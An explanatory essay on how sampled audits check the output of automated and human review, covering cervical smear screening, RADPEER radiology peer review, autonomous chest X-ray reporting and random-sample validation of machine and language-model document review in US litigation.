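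There are other reasons for caution about Hologic's results. The teams always used the Genius last, after seeing the same slides twice, although with at least two weeks between rounds. About 36% of the slides were abnormal, compared with 2.6% in the Polish programme, and readers who expect more abnormal slides are likely to be more alert. The extra false alarms would also matter more in routine screening. The share of normal slides that teams read as abnormal or unreadable rose from 7.8% to 9.0%, which would mean about 1,200 more false alarms among 100,000 women with the Polish rate of abnormal smears.

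The half-slide workload rule may help explain why "no further review" has had no AI successor in the US. Filing a quarter of slides unread cut the AutoPap laboratories' readings by 18% at most, while the half-slide rule lets a cytotechnologist get through twice as many cases a day. A manufacturer can therefore offer the larger reduction in work without proving that slides can safely go unread. The rule also keeps a person answerable for each case, though that person spends less than half as long on it as CLIA originally allowed.

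## Radiology, where sampled peer review covers reports that are all signed

US laboratories must recheck a tenth of their negative smears before they report those cases. Radiologists also reread a sample of one another's work, but often months later, after a radiologist has signed the report and the patient's doctor has acted on it.

The best-known scheme is RADPEER, which belongs to the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional association that also accredits imaging facilities. According to the ACR's *Peer Learning FAQs*, the college developed scored peer review in 2000 in response to *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's report on medical mistakes.

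### Scoring the last report while reading the next

Suppose a man comes in for a chest CT and had another one last year. The radiologist reading the new scan will look at the old one anyway, to see what has changed. Under RADPEER she also scores the report that a colleague wrote about the old scan. As ACR's *Understanding RADPEER* points out, this requires no additional interpretation. The current scale from ACR has three points:

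| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report |
| 2 | The reviewer disagrees, but the miss is understandable |
| 3 | The reviewer disagrees, and radiologists should get this right most of the time |

For a 2 or a 3, the reviewer can add "b" if the discrepancy is likely to matter clinically, or "a" if it isn't. An older four-point version used 3 for a diagnosis that radiologists should usually make and 4 for one they should almost always make. Most published results use the older scale.

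Under ACR's *RADPEER User Instructions*, the group's own committee reviews and may amend any score of 2b or worse before it goes to the college. The college then sends back statistics for each physician and for the group. It knows physicians only by numbers that the group assigns, and Virginia law protects the reports from disclosure. This confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank, but patients and regulators can't use the scores to judge a radiologist.

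Radiologists often quote a sampling target of 5% of reports, but the American College of Radiology (ACR) does not require it. ACR's *RADPEER* sets no minimum number of reviews per physician and leaves any target to the group.

Accreditation made peer review hard to avoid. When the college added it to the accreditation rules, Diagnostic Imaging reported that a facility without RADPEER would need an equivalent programme, with regular random selection, a second reading by another radiologist, a four-point scale and statistics for each physician. The requirement covers CT, MR, nuclear medicine, PET and ultrasound, but not ordinary X-rays. Breast imaging facilities can choose to join RADPEER. A facility must take part and have a policy for acting on serious discrepancies, but the college sets no maximum error rate.

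The samples are often not random. Radiologists at one Pennsylvania hospital choose the cases they score, according to Diagnostic Imaging, while software at a medical centre in the same state draws them at random. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013) warn in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* that reviewers who are short of time skip cases, probably the most complex ones. Even a truly random sample could include only patients who came back for another scan of the same part of the body, so it would leave out someone whose tumour a radiologist missed and who then went to a different hospital.

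### What the reviewers find

O'Keeffe and colleagues tried to fix the selection problem at a practice of about 80 radiologists in Edmonton, Canada. From September 2009 to March 2010, software picked earlier reports at random and assigned 2,241 of them to ten reviewers. The reviewers scored 1,705 and agreed with 99.1% of those. They recorded significant discrepancies (3s and 4s on the older scale) in ten reports, or 0.6%, with a 95% range of 0.3% to 1.1%. One of the three researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

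Most other studies using the RADPEER scale found significant discrepancies in 0.2% to 0.8% of reports. The exception is a 1998 study of community hospitals, which predates the programme and found a rate of 3.0%.

Findings labeled "significant" can be harmless, because a 3 or 4 on the older scale records only how obvious the finding was. The ten Edmonton cases included a stable calcified spot on a shoulder blade as well as signs of poor blood flow to the heart.

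The 535 unscored reports could also change the error rate. One reviewer completed all assigned reviews and another only 26%. Some of the gaps had technical causes, such as old images missing from the archive, but nobody recorded the reasons. If 2% of the unscored reports contained a significant error, the overall rate would be 0.9% instead of 0.6%. Financial auditors may have to count a selected item as an error when they can't test it. By that rule, the rate would be about 24%.

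There is direct evidence that reviewers let minor errors go. At a children's hospital whose programme allowed comments, reviewers gave some reports a 1, meaning full agreement, but wrote criticisms that warranted a 2. Reviewers also differ widely in how often they give a 2. Within one institution, 2s made up between 0% and 7.3% of each radiologist's scores.

The evidence that serious errors go unrecorded is less direct. In research studies where radiologists read the same images independently, they can disagree 30% of the time or more. O'Keeffe and colleagues attribute some of the gap between this rate and the rate in peer review to the studies' use of more abnormal images and their requirement that readers record more findings. They also mention a simpler explanation, that radiologists don't like to criticise colleagues.

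Checks on trainees turn up far more errors. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants reread 993 urgent CT and MRI scans that residents had reported overnight. They disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, and 5.6% of all the reports contained an error serious enough to change the patient's treatment. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, which covered 1,250 CT scans, found that 14% of trainees' provisional reports differed from the consultants' final ones and that 3% scored 3b. Trainees make more mistakes than the experienced radiologists whom RADPEER mostly covers, and urgent CT scans are harder to read than the X-rays and mammograms in Edmonton. Consultants also have good reason to look hard at a trainee's draft because they are about to sign it, whereas a RADPEER reviewer is commenting on a report that someone else signed last year. Part of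 the tenfold gap therefore probably comes from how closely the reviewers look.

Reviewers also disagree with each other about what counts as an error. Bender, Linnau and colleagues (2012), in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, gave 21 radiologists 25 cases that earlier reviewers had scored as 3 or 4. The researchers measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.11 on the full scale and 0.20 when the question was only whether a case deserved further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, the raters didn't agree that there was a discrepancy.

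This test was a somewhat unfair measure of the scale because all 25 cases were already in dispute. Kappa tends to be low when the cases are all of one kind, and raw agreement would be much higher on a normal mix, where most reports are plainly right. But the disputed cases decide a radiologist's score. Someone with a single 3 in a year might have had none if a different colleague had reviewed the case. Panels may do better than single reviewers. A quality committee in Edmonton upheld all ten significant discrepancies there, although the cases it reviewed had already been marked as errors.

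### How many reviews it takes to spot a weaker reader

One purpose of RADPEER is to compare radiologists. Suppose an average reader makes a significant error in 1% of reports and a weaker reader does so in 2%, and suppose for now that reviewers catch every error. Telling the two readers apart then takes about 1,240 reviewed reports, the same number as for factory lots with those defect rates.

A busy radiologist might read 12,000 scans a year, so a 5% sample would give 600 reviews. Those reviews would find about 6 errors for the average reader and about 12 for the weaker one. The table shows how often a department would misjudge a reader, using a sensible cut-off for each number of reviews.

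| Reports reviewed | Errors needed to flag a reader | Chance of flagging the average reader | Chance of missing the weaker reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 26% | 55% |
| 456 | 7 | 18% | 19% |
| 600 | 9 | 15% | 15% |
| 1,240 | 19 | 5% | 10% |

The first row is roughly the number of reviews the Edmonton pilot collected per radiologist, since 57 radiologists had written most of the reports. The second row is a year's 5% sample if reviewers complete 76% of their assignments, as they did in Edmonton. Even if they completed all 600, the reviews would wrongly flag about nine people in a group of 57 average readers. Collecting 1,240 reviews takes a little over two years, and a radiologist's work can change in that time.

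The college's statistics also separate each physician's results by type of scan. If the 600 reviews cover four types equally, each type has 150. The expected number of errors per type is then 1.5 for the average reader and 3 for the weaker one, and differences between counts that small are mostly due to chance.

These figures assume that reviewers record every significant error. If they record only a third, the two readers appear to have error rates of 0.33% and 0.67%, and telling them apart takes about 3,700 reviews, or six years of 5% samples.

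The sample is better at detecting larger differences between radiologists. A radiologist who made significant errors in 5% of reports would have about 30 such reports in a year's sample, and even a lenient reviewer would notice some of them. For a whole department of 57 radiologists with 600 reviews each, the sample would also give the recorded error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, though it wouldn't show how many errors went unrecorded.

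### A sample that releases nothing

None of this has endangered patients much, because RADPEER isn't used to approve reports. A radiologist with ten years of perfect scores still reads the next scan and signs the report. One with poor scores may have to attend more training, but the department doesn't hold back their unreviewed reports, whereas a factory would hold back a batch whose sample failed.

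Sampled peer review happens too late to hold back a report. For most tests in the Edmonton programme, the software selected an earlier scan only if it was more than four days old, and an earlier scan can be years old. The average reader makes 120 significant errors a year. About 114 of them fall outside the 5% sample and will be found only through a later scan, a second opinion or the patient's illness.

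Under RADPEER, radiologists read every scan and then recheck 5% of them. The second check can be small, late and inconsistent because the first one exists. RADPEER is therefore not a precedent for releasing AI-written reports that no radiologist has read. The sample would have to provide the assurance that the signature provides now, and reviewers with a kappa of 0.11 can't provide it.

### Peer learning, and what accreditation now accepts

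Many radiologists concluded that RADPEER wasn't worth the time. In the published studies, reviewers find a significant discrepancy in one of every 125 to 500 reports (O'Keeffe and colleagues say 125 to 200, but their lowest rate, 0.2%, is one in 500). One critic, Donnelly, told Radiology Today that the system "required a lot of everyone's time to do, and nobody saw results". The college's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* (ACR, 2021) acknowledges that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown that scored review meaningfully affects radiologists' performance or validly measures it.

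The alternative is peer learning, in which radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including mistakes and "great calls", and discuss them as a group without giving scores. Each case is chosen because someone thought it was instructive, whereas about 99% of the cases in a random sample are ones a colleague got right. The Edmonton pilot had a similar feature. Radiologists could look up its significant discrepancies online, and 67% of them found those cases valuable. Only 26% said that their own reviews had prompted them to read up on a subject or attend a course.

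Accreditation delayed the change from scoring to peer learning for some years. According to the ACR's *Accreditations for Peer learning New Pathway*, a 2017 article in *Radiology* urged regulators to accept peer learning in place of scoring. Participants at a 2020 summit were told that the ACR already accepted it, but others there objected that its written requirements didn't specifically allow it, which made practice leaders reluctant to switch.

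In 2026 a facility can meet the requirement in either way, according to ACR:

| | Scored peer review | Peer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | Random, on a regular schedule, and representative of each physician's work | Routine work, conferences and incident reports, and not random |
| Judgement | A graded level of agreement or concern | Discussion of errors and good catches |
| Records | Statistics for each physician and the facility, by type of scan | Number of cases submitted, share of radiologists meeting their targets, and resulting improvements |
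| Use in judging individuals | Allows comparison between physicians | The facility must keep the content out of performance evaluations |

The best defence of random scoring is in the last row. A facility that keeps peer learning separate from performance evaluations needs another way to find out that someone is doing badly. Submitted cases can't provide an error rate because radiologists choose them, and a weak reader's mistakes may never appear among them if his colleagues are too polite to submit them. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires performance measures for each provider, though ACR notes that these don't have to come from scored review.

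This is a good argument for a random sample but a weaker one for RADPEER as most groups have used it, because reviewers know the first reader's conclusion before they look and each radiologist gets too few reviews. A department that wanted to compare its readers would need second readers to interpret a few hundred scans each without seeing the first report, which would take far more work than scoring an old report in passing. Peer learning seems the better use of the same hours if the aim is fewer mistakes. The evidence that it reduces mistakes is also weak, and O'Keeffe and colleagues called for studies of whether peer review changes later performance at all.

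The college may be settling on a mixture of scored review and group learning. It announced that ACR's *RADPEER QI*, due in summer 2026, would combine the two on one platform. But a facility can already hold accreditation without anyone rereading a random sample of its reports. The college can do without the sample because a physician still signs every report.

### X-rays that nobody reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, removes that signature for some patients. It examines adult chest X-rays and issues the report itself when it classifies one as normal with high confidence. The rest go to radiologists with the suspicious areas marked. Sectra, a medical imaging company, now owns Oxipit (AuntMinnie, *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*). Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* describes the normal X-rays as "signed off automatically, without a radiologist read", although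 no named person has approved the reports.

In 2022 ChestLink became the first autonomous imaging product to receive a CE mark, the certificate that lets companies sell medical devices in Europe. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* says the mark opens 32 European markets. The mark allows hospitals to buy the device, but national law may still require a person to sign the report.

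There is a lot of evidence, but its quality varies. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical use. They work at a centre run by Moscow's health department, and one of the 11 studies is their own. They rated five of the studies at high risk of bias, and only two were prospective, using X-rays as they came in.

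The next table uses counts from the review, some of which its researchers reconstructed from published accuracy figures. An X-ray is "cleared" if the AI classified it as normal.

| Study | X-rays | Cleared | Abnormal X-rays that the AI cleared | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (ChestLink) | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 7.7% |
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 885 (53%) | 18 of 225 (8%) | 2.0% |
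| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 936,252 (72%) | 749 of 19,632 (4%) | 0.08% |
| Indian health system | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 (99.8%) | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 0.10% |

The last two columns favor different systems. ChestLink in Denmark cleared the smallest share of abnormal X-rays, yet 7.7% of the X-rays it cleared were abnormal, because nearly three-quarters of those hospital patients had something wrong. The Indian system cleared a third of the abnormal X-rays, but 99.9% of those it cleared were normal because so few people in that group were ill.

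An audit that samples only cleared X-rays measures the last column. In India, a random sample of 299 cleared X-rays would have had a 74% chance of containing no misses. The hospital could then have claimed an error rate under 1% for a system that missed one sick patient in three. To estimate the share of sick patients missed, the auditor also needs the flagged X-rays. A sample of 3,000 cleared X-rays would find about three misses, which implies about 1,000 across the whole million, while the AI correctly flagged only 2,022.

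The Danish study is reassuring about ChestLink but small. AuntMinnie reported that ChestLink could remove up to 28% of normal X-rays from the workload, which was under 9% of all the X-rays. Louis Plesner, who led the study, said his group found no major mistakes by the algorithm, according to AuntMinnie. With 130 X-rays cleared, the 95% upper bound on the rate of major mistakes is 2.3%. Oxipit (2022) announced that a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care patients also found no critical misses. ChestLink cleared 36.4% of the normal X-rays there, so the bound falls to about one in 1,200 at best.

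Other products may do worse. In the Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), three chest radiologists judged every eligible X-ray from two weeks at two hospitals. The commercial system tested missed 18 of the 225 abnormal X-rays.

The best recent test is a silent trial in England, in which an AI judged incoming chest X-rays without affecting anyone's care (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*). The AI and the radiologists agreed that 18.5% of the X-rays were normal. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found 412 cases in which the software that classified the radiologists' reports had misread them, and 31 clinically significant misses by the AI. The researchers put the miss rate at 0.05%.

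That figure implies about 62,000 X-rays in total. If that total includes every X-ray in the trial, the rate among those the AI would have cleared is higher, about 0.27%, or one in 370. Experts also rechecked only the disagreements between the radiologist and the AI, so when both missed a tumour, the trial counted the X-ray as correctly read as normal.

### Who would audit the unread reports

Oxipit asks hospitals to test ChestLink before letting it work alone. A hospital first runs it on past X-rays to see what share it could safely handle. Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists then validate its reports during a supervised period, as HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes. Once ChestLink is working alone, Oxipit provides a page of real-time updates and daily summaries. These show which X-rays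 ChestLink reported, but someone has to look at the images to know whether the reports were right.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists normally discover each other's errors by comparing readings, which they can't do when no human has read the X-ray. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. They doubt that waiting for complaints would work, because hospitals report few of the problems they have with medical devices. A random selection might also keep radiologists in practice, since people who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

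They don't say how large the selection should be, and it would have to be large. Suppose the AI clears 10,000 X-rays a year and radiologists reread 5% of them. If all 500 are normal, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.6%, or about 60 patients a year. If the true rate were 0.27%, the AI would miss 27 patients, and the sample would include none of them about a quarter of the time. Supporting a claim of under 0.1% takes 2,995 rereads with no misses, so radiologists would still do 30% of the reading that the AI was meant to save.

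Hospitals can also test an AI product on a sample of X-rays before they buy it. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, tested a different product, qXR, on 522 randomly chosen chest X-rays from one English NHS trust. Several of the researchers work for qXR's manufacturer. Only 64 of the X-rays were abnormal, so even if the AI had caught all of them, its true miss rate for abnormal X-rays could still have been as high as about 4.6%.

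### Why a person still signs in Britain and America

UK law does not allow ChestLink to work alone. Nash and colleagues explain that, under the regulations on medical radiation, a human operator has to be the final signatory of each report. The report is also supposed to be a clinical evaluation, which considers more than the image. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. At a UK conference in 2025, Oxipit (2025) heard that objections seemed to fade if a radiologist signed the automatic report and the hospital had robust quality checks. However, the radiologist might sign the report without reading the X-ray.

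The pressure to change the law comes from the backlog. About 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report, and the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Nash and colleagues want the radiology colleges, regulators, industry and patients to agree on what safety level would justify an amendment. Patients may need persuading. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed letting it work alone.

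Nobody has settled who would be liable for a miss. Manufacturers' instructions usually make the health professional who uses the device responsible, which makes little sense when no professional has seen the X-ray. Speakers at the European Congress of Radiology in 2026 still held that a human is ultimately responsible, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026). With ChestLink, that could be the head of the department or whoever chose to switch it on. The RCR's position, *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare*, published in January 2026, includes a section on monitoring AI after hospitals start using it.

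The American College of Radiology (ACR) has opposed autonomous reading for years. It and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that software working without a physician should not come into use yet, as AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reported. In a narrower, more recent dispute, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. The college responded in February 2026 that any exempt device should go only to facilities whose users can interpret the images without it, and described AI as supporting expert judgement rather than replacing it (ACR, 2026). It also asked the FDA to require manufacturers to take part in an independent national registry that compares how devices perform at different sites. The college's council has since approved its first practice parameter (a formal guideline)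 for imaging AI (ACR, 2026).

The head of New York City's public hospital system told a conference that the system could replace many radiologists with AI if regulation allowed, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). In June the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval, to a product that drafts chest X-ray reports. Its maker, Aidoc (2026), says clinicians will keep final approval.

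American radiologists also have a practical objection to taking over the checking. The ACR told the FDA that they receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI. A department that cleared X-rays automatically would have to reread its 3,000 a year without being paid for it.

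## Litigation documents, where courts accept a sampled check of machine review

While a radiologist signs off on each patient's scan, a litigation lawyer may sign a single response covering a software search of millions of emails, most of which no lawyer has read. US federal courts have accepted this practice since 2012, usually with a check in which lawyers read a random sample of the documents the software discarded.

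### What the lawyer signs

During discovery, the stage before a civil trial in a US federal court, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each response. The signature certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and is reasonable given the needs of the case and the amount at stake.

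The lawyer doesn't have to certify that the search found everything. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), women suing the advertising group Publicis and its subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination argued that the lawyer must. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck wrote that the words "complete and correct" in the certification rule apply only to initial disclosures, in which each side lists the witnesses and exhibits that may support its own case. He added that no lawyer could honestly certify completeness with over three million emails to search. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois did apply those words to an ordinary response, but it also held that the response need not be perfect, so the standard is probably much the same in practice.

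Reading every document is often too expensive. MSL estimated a cost of $5 per document, or $15 million for three million emails. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a RAND survey that found reading and sorting documents made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic evidence. Ahmadia and two of the four colleagues work for Relativity, which sells document review software.

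### How software sorts the documents

In technology-assisted review, lawyers who know the case first label a set of documents as relevant or not. The software learns which patterns of language go with each label and scores all the other documents, for example from 0 to 100. The lawyers also label a random set, which they keep out of the training, and compare their labels with the software's predictions. If the two differ too often, the lawyers label more examples and retrain the software. When more examples stop helping, they choose a cut-off score, read the documents above it, and discard the rest unread.

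In a newer version, the software keeps learning from every label and puts the documents most likely to be relevant first. Lawyers stop when they are finding few relevant ones. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that lawyers may never read documents the model scores poorly throughout.

Under MSL's plan, its senior lawyers would read over 12,000 documents, or about 0.4% of the collection, in addition to those the software rated relevant. They would label a random sample of 2,399 emails, further documents that they picked by judgement or keyword search, and 4,000 more that matched the plaintiffs' keywords. They would then check at least 500 documents in each of seven training rounds, and finally a random 2,399 of the documents the software had discarded.

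### Checking the discarded pile

The final sample is an elusion test. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Lawyers use it to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

Suppose the software discards a million documents. Lawyers read a random 2,400 of them and find 12 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.5%, which implies that the software missed about 5,000 relevant documents. If the review found 20,000 relevant documents, there were about 25,000 in total, and recall is about 80%.

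The 95% range around that figure is roughly 70% to 89%. The sample looks large, but the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the 12 relevant documents in it. Another random sample of the same size could well have contained 7 or 18. Chance variation in a small count is roughly its square root, about 3.5 here, and the 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction. The number missed could therefore be anywhere from about 2,600 to 8,700. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as much reading, as this table shows for the same pile and the same elusion rate:

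| Discards read | Relevant ones found | Cost at $5 each | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | $3,000 | 58–95% |
| 2,400 | 12 | $12,000 | 70–89% |
| 9,600 | 48 | $48,000 | 75–84% |
| 38,400 | 192 | $192,000 | 78–82% |

Lawyers usually get a sample size of about 2,400 by asking for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The formula assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant, and gives 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02², or 2,401, with a small reduction for the size of the collection. But two percentage points of a million documents is 20,000, as many as the review found. The actual margin is smaller because few discards are relevant, but it still covers thousands of documents, so a lawyer who reports only "95% confidence, plus or minus 2%" tells the other side very little about recall.

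A low elusion rate can also be mistaken for high recall. In one of Ahmadia and colleagues' examples, 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. The software discards 900,000 documents, 5% of which are relevant, so the review misses 45,000 relevant documents and recall is 55%. The Indian X-ray system, which missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, had the same problem.

In another of their examples, lawyers find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discarded documents and estimate recall at 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%. Even that range is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the total number of relevant documents, which was also estimated from a sample.

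The test also depends on how accurately people read the sample. If they overlook a quarter of the relevant documents, the sample contained 16 instead of the 12 they found, the review missed about 6,700 relevant documents instead of 5,000, and recall is 75%.

### What the early studies compared

Judge Peck accepted imperfect software partly because he thought the alternatives were worse. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents from a train accident, aiming to find at least 75% of those relevant to each of 51 requests. They believed they had succeeded, but on average they had found 20%.

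Later studies compared software with people who read everything. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot found in 2010 that two computer systems matched an earlier human review at least as well as a second group of people did. The human reviewers agreed with each other about 70–75% of the time. In 2011 Maura Grossman, a litigator, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, reported that technology-assisted review could be more accurate than exhaustive manual review while requiring people to read only 1.9% of the documents on average. In their data, human reviewers missed 20% to 75% of the relevant documents.

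These studies are old, and they tested particular systems on particular collections. The 2010 study also measured accuracy against a human review that contained mistakes. Grossman and Cormack cautioned that not all technology-assisted reviews are equally good. The studies are strong evidence against treating a full human reading as the gold standard, but a judge can't use them to determine whether the software worked on the emails in a new case. That requires sampling the documents the software discarded in that case.

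### From one agreed plan to settled practice

Both sides in the Publicis case accepted the software but disagreed about how to use it. MSL wanted to read and produce only the 40,000 top-scoring documents, at a cost of $200,000. Peck called this "a pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew how many important documents scored below that cut-off. He approved the plan for training the software but postponed the decision on the cut-off until the results were in. His reasons for approving the plan included the volume of email, the cost and weakness of the alternatives, and MSL's offer to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it labelled, including the irrelevant ones.

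The plaintiffs complained that the plan didn't say how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before the review failed, a limit that factory inspectors call the acceptance number. Peck replied that the result shouldn't depend on the count alone. One "hot" (highly relevant) document might require more training, while several that added nothing new might not matter.

This is a sensible way to judge what the sample finds, but sampling is a poor way to look for hot documents. If 100 of them were among a million discards, a sample of 2,400 would have only a 21% chance of including at least one.

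The district judge upheld the ruling in April 2012. A year later the federal appeals court refused the plaintiffs' request to intervene, according to the case index at ComplexDiscovery.

In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, a dispute between two mining companies, Peck (2015) wrote that it was by then "black letter law" that courts would let a party use technology-assisted review if it wanted to. Courts had refused to force the method on unwilling parties, but in both cases he cited, the party had already spent over $1 million, in one on keyword searches and in the other on keyword filtering followed by technology-assisted review. He thought it unclear what a court would do if asked before a party had spent anything. He also thought it wrong to hold technology-assisted review to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because parties would avoid it if they expected legal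 fights over it to cost more than it saved.

Rio Tinto and Vale agreed to sample the documents discarded in machine review, with a margin of error of two percentage points. Each would tell the other how many documents it had discarded, how many it had sampled, how many of those were relevant, and the estimated recall. Each would also hand over any relevant documents found in the sample, except privileged ones. If a party first used keywords to shrink the collection, it also had to sample the documents the keywords excluded. Each party had to review every document the software couldn't process.

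In the Rockford case, the court ordered a sample over one side's objection. The city was suing the drug maker Mallinckrodt over the price of its drug Acthar. The parties had agreed to search by keyword, and the city wanted Mallinckrodt to sample the documents that matched no keyword. The company said this would be expensive but offered no evidence. The judge found that sampling was a reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g) and that it was proportionate, because large sums were at stake and Mallinckrodt held most of the relevant information. If the city wanted more searching after the sample, it would have to justify the expense, and the judge might consider making it share the cost.

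### A blind test for software and people

Gilbert (2018), an order by another magistrate judge in Illinois in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a more demanding check. Maura Grossman served as special master, an expert the court appoints to help manage a case, as she had in the Rio Tinto case.

A party that uses software has to draw a random sample from each of three piles. These are the documents that the review found relevant, those that a person read and rejected, and those that the software discarded unread. It mixes the samples together, and a lawyer who knows the case labels all 3,000 documents without knowing which pile each came from or how anyone had labelled it before. The result might look like this (the counts are invented, but the sample sizes come from the order):

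| Pile | Size | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found relevant | 25,000 | 500 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 75,000 | 500 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Discarded by software | 900,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 3,600 |

Recall is 20,000 out of 25,100, or about 80%, with a range of roughly 70% to 87%. The elusion test alone would have missed the 1,500 documents that people had wrongly rejected.

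The order describes recall of 70–80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it doesn't make that a pass mark. Adequacy also depends on what the review missed, so a review with lower recall may be adequate and one with higher recall may not be. If the rejected piles still hold a substantial number of relevant documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party continues the review and repeats the test.

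The order requires a party whose lawyers read every document to pass the same test, with 2,500 documents drawn from those the lawyers rejected. It treats careful human reading as a method with its own error rate, which fits the evidence from the early studies. Hospitals and regulators, by contrast, have long judged machines against radiologists and cytotechnologists.

Weiner and Backhouse (2019) objected that the protocol isn't best practice, and that neither the procedural rules nor industry guidance requires this much disclosure or the opponent's involvement in validating the review. They were right that one court's order doesn't bind everyone else. Peck had made a similar point about the Rio Tinto protocol, which he approved because the parties had agreed to it.

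The order also has a gap because it measures recall only within the collection left after keywords and other filters have removed documents, and it assumes this collection is adequate. If the keywords kept 60% of the relevant documents and the review found 80% of those, overall recall would be 48%, but measured recall would still be 80%.

The producing party's own lawyer also does the labelling. The opponent receives a table of all 3,000 labels and any newly found relevant documents that aren't privileged, but doesn't see the documents the lawyer called irrelevant. In the simpler elusion test above, relabelling 4 of the 12 relevant documents as irrelevant would raise estimated recall from 80% to about 86%. MSL promised to show the plaintiffs the whole final sample except privileged documents, which would have let them see borderline calls like these.

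### Review by language models

With large language models, written instructions replace the labelled examples. A lawyer writes a prompt describing what counts as relevant, and the model applies it to each document and explains its answer. Lawyers compare the model's answers with their own on a small set of documents and revise the prompt until the two mostly agree. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing the revised prompt on a random sample of about 1,000 documents before running it on the whole collection, and sampling again at the end. A failed early test costs far less than a failed review of the whole collection.

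They also advise repeating the test if the prompt, the model or the mix of documents changes. The model's answers may vary slightly between runs. Its explanations may not reflect how it reached those answers, so a convincing explanation can't replace the sample. Whoever writes the prompt shouldn't see the documents in the control set, or the test becomes too easy.

Early accuracy figures are high, but some come from companies that sell the software. A 2024 Relativity study reported recall of 96% for its language model and about 55% for human reviewers. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, no court precedent specifically addresses generative AI in document review, so lawyers are relying on rulings about older software. They argue that courts should accept the new method on the same terms, because sampling measures the results regardless of what produced them. This is a good argument for using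 the same test if the test is strict.

Two of their recommendations would make the check less strict. The first is to have reviewers label the final sample blind, then let them see the model's answers, reconsider the documents where they disagree, and log any changes. Some of those changes will correct real mistakes, but reviewers may also defer to the model, which would raise its measured recall. Reporting recall both before and after the second pass would be fairer.

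The second is to use a single sample for a collection in which people review some documents, older software sorts others, and a language model handles the rest. In their worked example, the model handles half of a collection of one million documents, and the review finds 350 of the 400 relevant documents in the sample, a recall of 87.5%. Suppose half of those 400 came from the model's share. The model could have found only 155 of its 200 (78%) while the other two methods together found 195 of theirs. Ahmadia and colleagues treat separate tests of each method as optional, because courts judge the production as a whole. But the lawyer also has to decide whether to trust the model on the next collection, and the combined recall is little help in making that decision.

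Recent orders leave much of the detail to the parties. In 2024, in litigation over social media and teenagers, a federal court in California required each side to take reasonable steps to validate its review, without specifying them. The same year, in a case about sexual assaults on Uber passengers, that court required Uber to disclose recall and the proportion of relevant documents but set no target for either. The parties also disputed whether Uber had to reveal the counts behind those figures, which matter because a recall of 80% could be based on 12 relevant discarded documents or on 192. In 2025, drug companies and plaintiffs in litigation over insulin prices agreed that a validation sample was needed but disputed which documents it should come from.

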